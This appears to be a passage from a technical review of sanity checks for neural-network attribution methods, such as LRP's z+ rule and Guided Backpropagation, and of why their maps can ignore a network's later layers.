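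With no ground truth for a correct map, it is easy to blame the network when an explanation looks unreasonable. Standard image collections also make the problem hard to notice because, as Sixt and colleagues point out, pictures in MNIST, CIFAR and ImageNet contain only one class of object. If that object is a cat, a map that highlights the most prominent object will look like a good explanation of "cat". The failure becomes obvious only when a picture contains both a cat and a dog and someone asks for an explanation of "dog".

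Some numerical tests also fail to detect whether a method ignores the later layers. ROAR, for example, removes the pixels that a method ranks highest, retrains the network and measures how much accuracy it loses. Guided Backpropagation and Integrated Gradients do equally badly on ROAR, worse than a random ranking, although of the two only Guided Backpropagation ignores the later layers.

The collapse might also be harmless in some applications. Böhle and colleagues used LRP-α1β0 to locate evidence of Alzheimer's disease in MRI scans. Sixt and colleagues suggest that local, low-level features are sufficient here because they predict the disease, which affects the whole brain and so leaves little conflicting evidence in the scans. This is a reasonable argument for using the map to find abnormal-looking tissue, but a weaker one for using it to explain the diagnosis, because a fully collapsed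 map would show the same pattern for "healthy".

### Tests by other groups

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) tested whether attribution maps would reveal a programming error that had reset some of a network's weights before use. They reset VGG-16's weights from the top layer down and compared the maps by SSIM and rank correlation. The maps from Guided Backpropagation, Deconv, deep Taylor decomposition, PatternNet, PatternAttribution and LRP-SPAF (a preset that combines several LRP rules) did not reveal the damage to the later layers. These results, from a different research team, agree closely with the earlier ones.

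The same methods did better at a different task. Adebayo and colleagues trained a classifier on birds pasted onto sky and dogs pasted onto bamboo forest, so that it learned to rely on the background. All the methods they tested, including the ones that had missed the reset weights, gave the background substantial relevance. However, for the comparison with the highest scores, they built the reference map partly from the method's own map of the background alone, so a method that simply traces visible structure could do well.

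They also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. The participants saw pictures of dogs with the classifier's predictions and attribution maps, then rated how likely they were to recommend the classifier for sale. They firmly rejected a classifier whose top layer had been reset, but they based this on its wrong labels and rarely on the maps. They were less certain about a classifier that relied on the background, and some still recommended it. The study used only gradient maps, SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image) and Integrated Gradients, so it can't show whether a collapsed map would mislead people. It does suggest that even maps that respond to the weights may not help people much in finding faults, at least when they can judge the labels themselves.

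Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, measured the effect of multiplying by the input, which had preserved outlines in the 2018 test. When they left the multiplication out of Integrated Gradients on Inception, the map soon looked random as they randomized the weights, and its SSIM with the original map was roughly half as high as with the multiplication. DeepLIFT without the multiplication also responded to the weights, as the results of Sixt and colleagues would predict.

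Kokhlikyan and colleagues repeated the randomization on BERT, a language model they had trained to recognize positive and negative film reviews. Integrated Gradients explanations changed completely with or without the multiplication, and their median cosine similarity to the originals was close to zero. Each word enters BERT as a long list of numbers, and adding up the scores over that list lets positive and negative values cancel. Conclusions about image maps therefore may not hold for text. These text results cover only Integrated Gradients, so they do not show how the z+ rule would behave in a language model.

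The network's design also matters. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues, 2023) applied Guided Backpropagation to three networks that find and label objects in photographs. On one of them, EfficientDet-D0, the maps became noise as the weights were randomized. Guided Backpropagation removes negative values at ReLUs, and this network has none, so the method reduces to the plain gradient. This fits the view that removing negative values causes the method's insensitivity. But the comparison used only 15 images, and the networks differ in many other ways.

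Class-insensitive maps can also arise without modified backpropagation. *CASE* (2025) reports nearly identical maps for different classes from many methods that, like Grad-CAM, combine a convolutional layer's activations. Similar maps are therefore a reason to suspect a rank-one collapse, but confirming it requires a measure such as CSC.

*Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks* (2026) found the same pattern on VGG-16. It compared several propagation rules, and all but one ranked the pixels almost identically for the predicted class and for a second class. The exception was LRP-0, another name for LRP-z, but its map was hard to use even though it avoided the collapse. Half of the map's values were negative, the sign alternated from pixel to pixel, and 92% of the logit went to the bias terms instead of the image. On a test that scores maps by altering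 pixels, it did barely better than a random map.

*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) extended the randomization test to ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. After complete randomization, the map from LRP-α2β1 still had a rank correlation of 0.454 with the original, ignoring signs, the highest of any method tested on that network. On VGG-16, LRP-ε, which is LRP-z with a small stabilizing term, kept a correlation of 0.341. LRP-z does not collapse, so the similarity that remains for LRP-ε may well come from multiplication by the input.

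The same work also compared the paths that relevance takes through the network, not just where it ends up. The paths differed sharply as soon as the last layer was random, even when the maps still looked alike. This is expected from a collapsing rule, since relevance can leave the output by different paths and still spread over the pixels in much the same way.

Artificial data can provide the ground truth that real data lack. *Graph neural network explanations reveal a topological signature of disease-associated hubs* (2026) used networks that classify graphs, and the researchers chose in advance which nodes determined the answer. When those nodes formed a clear structure, LRP-ε and LRP-γ (which favours positive contributions but keeps negative ones) always ranked a correct node first and placed 93% to 98% of the relevance on the correct nodes. The z+ and αβ rules ranked a correct node first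 only about 60% to 64% of the time and placed 55% to 67% of the relevance on the correct nodes. All the rules performed poorly when the signal was sparse. The experiment did not measure whether the backward products had collapsed, so it can't show that collapse caused the z+ and αβ rules to do worse.

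## Later challenges to the test and to the explanation

A map that hardly changes when the later layers change might still point to the pixels that matter. In 2023 Binder and colleagues, several of whom had helped to create LRP, tested this on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with three networks (ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and EfficientNet-B0). For each map, they took the 30 patches with the highest average scores, replaced them one after another with patches from a blurred copy of the image, and recorded how far the network's prediction fell. It fell much further with Guided Backpropagation and several LRP variants than with the gradient, gradient times input or Integrated Gradients. Yet Guided Backpropagation did worse than those last three methods on the randomization test.

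The two results are compatible. ImageNet photographs usually show one prominent object, so a map can highlight the evidence for the predicted class even if the last layer had no influence on the map. The blurring test can't detect this failure because it never uses a map for a second class. Binder and colleagues also admit that partly blurred images are unnatural and that altering patches in other ways would give different scores.

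They object to randomization on similar grounds. Nobody deploys a network with random top layers, so they doubt that the test measures anything useful in practice. But this objection doesn't apply to the random-logit test from 2020, which leaves the trained network unchanged.

### Noisy maps get good scores

The objection to SSIM is more technical. For two matching patches $A$ and $B$ from two maps, SSIM multiplies two factors. One compares the patches' means, and the other compares how they vary:

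$$\frac{2\,\mathrm{cov}(A,B)+C}{\mathrm{var}(A)+\mathrm{var}(B)+C}$$

Here $C$ is a small constant. If both variances are 0.04 and $C$ is 0.0009, this factor is about 0.51 when the covariance is 0.02 and about 0.01 when the covariance is zero.

Low similarity counts as success in the randomization test, so unrelated noise does extremely well. Binder and colleagues prove that, for fixed means and nonnegative covariance, the expected size of the SSIM score is smallest when the covariance is zero. Gradients in deep ReLU networks behave much like noise, which gives gradient maps an advantage unrelated to how well they explain the network.

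This affects part of the 2020 evidence. SSIM scores can't rank the methods that did not collapse, because a lower score may only reflect a noisier map. But noise lowers SSIM, so it can't explain why the collapsing methods scored close to 1. CSC doesn't use SSIM, and the theorem needs no similarity measure.

Hedström and colleagues tried to repair the test. Their "Smooth" version averages each map over several noisy copies of the input before comparing maps. Their "Efficient" version doesn't compare maps, but measures how much more complex the map becomes after the whole network is randomized. This avoids the trouble with SSIM, but it isn't suited to testing whether a method ignores the later layers, because a z+ map could pass just by depending on the early ones.

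### What randomization leaves unchanged

Binder and colleagues also argue that a correct map should keep some of its structure when the top layers are randomized. If the early layers don't respond to a pixel, the later layers can't either, so the pixel should score close to zero before and after randomization. To illustrate this, they kept VGG-16 intact up to layer 12, randomized the rest with five different seeds and made LRP maps. Lake surfaces, skin and grass stayed irrelevant, while the outline of a fish and the contours of fingers stayed visible.

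Skip connections preserve more of a network's output when a layer is randomized. When Binder and colleagues randomized a single convolution near the output of ResNet-34, the 1,000 logits remained clearly correlated with their old values. The LRP map barely changed, because most of the relevance went through the skip connection around the random layer. Since the network had changed only a little, a completely different map would have misrepresented it.

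This is a good reason not to expect large changes after randomizing one layer in a residual network. It explains less about the 2020 results, because Sixt and colleagues used the cascading version of the test, which begins with the final dense layer. No skip connection bypasses that layer in ResNet-50, and VGG-16 has no skip connections.

The third argument covers any ReLU network. Suppose one group of neurons is at least ten times as active as another group of the same size, and both feed into a neuron through random weights centred on zero. When the stronger group's total contribution is positive, the chance that the weaker group contributes more is at most about 3%. If the weaker group has a hundred times as many neurons, the limit rises to 25%. Strongly activated regions therefore tend to dominate the map, whatever the weights above them. The proof covers only one neuron, but the VGG-16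 maps suggest the effect extends to whole networks.

But random weights can also reverse a region's sign. In a picture of a cat and a dog, both animals may activate the network strongly, and a map for "dog" could reasonably give the dog positive scores and the cat negative ones. The z+ rule gives the whole map one sign, so it can't show this difference. Binder and colleagues themselves recommend signed scores.

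They suggest that randomizing the layers from the input upwards might be more informative, because it removes the strongly activated features. That would test something different, since a method could pass without using the later layers.

Despite their criticism, Binder and colleagues accept that changing a network's parameters should change its explanations. They would keep the test as a yes-or-no check for whether randomization has any effect, but they object to using its scores to rank the methods that pass. The main 2020 finding still holds when the test is used this way, because the collapsing methods' maps hardly changed under randomization.

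### Maps that find the right object for any answer

Yona and Greenfeld (2021) showed in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that the outcome of the test also depends on the task the network has learned. When an image shows only a single digit, the maps of a trained and a random network can differ only slightly, because the digit is the only thing to highlight. They treat the task as a confounder because it determines both what the network learns and which images the researcher tests.

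They therefore designed tasks in which the correct map should look different from a random network's map. In one, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to pictures of digits, and trained one network to name the digit and another to identify the addition. Both reached 99% accuracy. In another, they placed two small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained ResNet-18 to name the object that belonged to a chosen group of classes, which it did with about 77% accuracy. In their examples, Guided Backpropagation and the plain gradient both highlighted the right object, while maps from random networks highlighted both objects.

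Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the test gives no reason to prefer the gradient to Guided Backpropagation. Their experiments show that Guided Backpropagation can reveal what a network has learned. But they compared networks whose earlier layers differed too, and those layers could have learned to respond to espressos and not to baboons. They never kept the network fixed while changing the class to be explained, so a method that ignores the later layers could still pass their experiments. They agree that nobody should use a map that doesn't depend on the model to debug that model.

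A dispute over visual question answering separates these possibilities more clearly. In *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, Arras, Osman and Samek (2020) compared ten attribution methods on computer-generated scenes with questions about the objects in them. They knew which pixels belonged to the objects relevant to each question, so they could check whether the maps highlighted those pixels. In the 2022 version, they reported that LRP-α1β0 highlighted the target objects particularly well, and suggested that the collapse might become important only in networks with very many layers. However, the collapse had already appeared in a six-layer CIFAR-10 network in 2020, which counts against this suggestion.

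Sixt and Landgraf (2022), in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, repeated the experiment. They trained the same type of network to 93.47% accuracy, close to the 93.3% that Arras and colleagues had reached. They made 1,000 sets of three maps, one for the correct answer, one for a wrong answer of the same kind (such as "sphere" instead of "cube"), and one for the correct answer to a different question about the same scene. Changing the answer made no visible difference to the map, but changing the question moved the highlights to other objects. Pixels whose scores differed by nearly the full range were about ten times as common when the question changed as when the answer changed.

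The network's design explains how both results can be true. Its convolutional layers produce an 8×8 grid of features. The next stage combines the 64 locations into 4,096 pairs and includes an encoding of the question in each. The question therefore affects which neurons become active, and the z+ matrices contain those activations. Changing the question changes the matrices, whereas changing the answer changes only the vector they multiply.

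So Arras and colleagues could be right that the maps found the relevant object, even if Sixt and Landgraf were right that the maps did not explain the answer. If someone retrained only the final layers to answer "sphere" instead of "cube", the map would look the same.

### Alignment with the input

The theorem about non-negative matrices doesn't cover Guided Backpropagation or RectGrad, although their maps look much like z+ maps and fail in similar ways. Zheng, Sang and Xu propose a common explanation in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*. They define alignment as the cosine similarity between a map and the input image. All of these methods discard part of the backward signal, which brings the remainder closer to the layer's activations. Zheng and colleagues call this a "negative filtering rule".

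In a random network with one hidden layer and enough filters, they prove that such a rule approximately recovers the input. Nie and colleagues had shown this for Guided Backpropagation with normally distributed weights. The newer proof covers more methods and requires only that the filters point in all directions equally. (For the z+ rule, the result describes the map before the final multiplication by the pixel values.)

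To extend the idea to deeper networks, Zheng and colleagues prove that relevance that matches a layer's activations produces better alignment in the layer below than random relevance does, so alignment can build up from layer to layer. When they replaced the gradient with one of these rules in more and more layers of VGG-16, starting from the top, the map became more similar to the input. On this account, randomizing the top layers makes little difference because random weights also produce alignment.

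The proof for deeper networks assumes that a layer's filters are perpendicular and equally long. Random weights in VGG-16 nearly satisfy this, but the trained weights deviate from it more, and alignment is weaker in the trained network. The theory is therefore less well supported for trained networks, which are the ones people want to explain. The rank-one argument for the z+ rule is better supported because it requires only non-negative matrices whose columns overlap enough.

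One of their experiments fits both accounts. They made some maps starting from only the strongest 10% of a layer's activations and others from only the weakest 10% of its nonzero activations. The two sets differed when the starting layer was early, but the difference shrank to nothing as the starting layer moved higher. They present this as evidence against the idea that strong activations explain the insensitivity. For the z+ rule, a rank-one collapse would also produce this result, because it makes different starting vectors end up pointing the same way.

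Zheng and colleagues designed another experiment to tell the theories apart, in which they deleted weights instead of randomizing them. In dense layers they kept the connections from only 0.25% of the input neurons, and in convolutions they kept only the first row and column of each kernel. The maps lost much more of their content than they did after randomization. Zheng and colleagues argue that this contradicts the rank-one theory, which they take to predict that no change to the top layers can affect the map.

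The theorem does not predict this, because it excludes matrices with zero or orthogonal columns, and deleting this many weights can produce both. In a dense layer with 4,096 inputs, each neuron would keep only about ten weights, and some neurons might have no active input with a positive weight.

Finite depth also matters because the collapse in convolutional networks happens locally first, so the later layers can still determine how much relevance each location gets. Random dense layers probably spread relevance over the image about as evenly as trained ones do, because they connect every location through many weights. With only a few inputs left, most of the image would receive very little relevance. The experiment is evidence against a complete collapse of the whole map, but not against a local one. It also suggests that randomization disturbs these methods fairly mildly, so a map that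 survives it may still change under other alterations to the later layers.

Both explanations can be right. The rank-one theorem explains why z+ maps for different classes point in the same direction, and alignment may explain why that direction looks like the input. For Guided Backpropagation and RectGrad, alignment is the better explanation.

Zheng and colleagues also see a use for such maps, which they suggest reading as pictures of the information a network retains rather than as scores of importance. To test this, they fed Guided Backpropagation maps back into a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 and measured how much its decision changed. When the decision changed little, the network was more likely to have classified the original image correctly. A map could be useful in this way without explaining why the network chose one class over another.

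### The theory behind the z+ rule

Sixt and Landgraf were mainly interested in deep Taylor decomposition, which had given the z+ rule theoretical support. A first-order Taylor expansion estimates a function at $x$ from its value and gradient at a root point $\tilde{x}$:

$$f(x)\approx f(\tilde{x})+\nabla f(\tilde{x})\cdot(x-\tilde{x})$$

A ReLU network divides its input space into regions and is linear within each one. The expansion is exact if $\tilde{x}$ lies in the same region as $x$, but the error has no general bound if it lies in another. Deep Taylor decomposition applies the expansion to one layer at a time, partly to avoid finding a root point for the whole network. Sixt and Landgraf prove that this doesn't enlarge the region where a root point may lie. The root point for a layer must still lie where all the layers above it together behave linearly.

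They then ask what happens if the root points stay the same under small changes to a layer's input. In that case, the relevance of the input becomes

$$R(x)=R(\tilde{x})+\nabla f_k(x)\odot(x-\tilde{x})$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. With a root point at zero that has no relevance, this is gradient times input. The elaborate procedure then leads back to the noisy gradient that it was supposed to improve on.

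If the root point moves with the input, the theory can justify almost any attribution map, because it doesn't restrict how the root point moves. For a neuron with one input $a$, weight $w$ and root point $\tilde{a}(a)$, the relevance is $w(a-\tilde{a}(a))$. The next step back uses the derivative of this relevance, $w(1-\tilde{a}'(a))$. If the root point is constant, the derivative is $w$. If the root point has the same value at the current input but moves three times as fast as $a$, the derivative is $-2w$. The z+ rule corresponds to one choice of movement, and the theory gives no strong reason to prefer it.

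Sixt and Landgraf also checked whether the root points used in practice lie in the permitted region. They built a random network with three layers of ten neurons and computed the root points for 1,000 inputs. Every point in the permitted region must have the same gradient as the input. For LRP-γ with γ = 1, only 38.70% of the root points did, and 13.85% gave exactly the same network output as the input, so the difference between the two points could not explain the output. None of the four rules they tested produced root points that were all in the permitted region.

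A small untrained network is enough to disprove a general guarantee, but it can't show how often the assumption fails in trained networks. The collapse comes from the non-negative matrices, not from this failure, since LRP-z, one of the four rules, also had root points outside the permitted region and does not collapse. The analysis does remove a theoretical reason to trust the z+ rule despite its collapse.

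### Current use and transformers

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) still lists failed sanity checks among the common problems of attribution methods. It recommends that researchers report the assumptions behind every map, including the rule that distributes relevance. This is essential for LRP because readers can't tell from the name alone whether a map depends on the later layers.

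The choice of rule matters in transformers too. AttnLRP, a 2024 extension of LRP to attention layers, uses LRP-ε in the linear layers of language models and LRP-γ for vision transformers, where LRP-ε gives noisy maps. Both rules keep negative contributions, so the theorem doesn't imply that they collapse. There is more reason to suspect that LRP-γ does, since it approaches the z+ rule as γ grows.

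After the 2026 randomization test on the vision transformer ViT-B/16, the LRP-α2β1 maps still resembled the originals. A collapse could explain this, but the skip connections around the transformer's attention and feed-forward layers could also preserve part of a map without one. Telling these explanations apart would require following random relevance vectors through the transformer's backward pass, as CSC does in convolutional networks.
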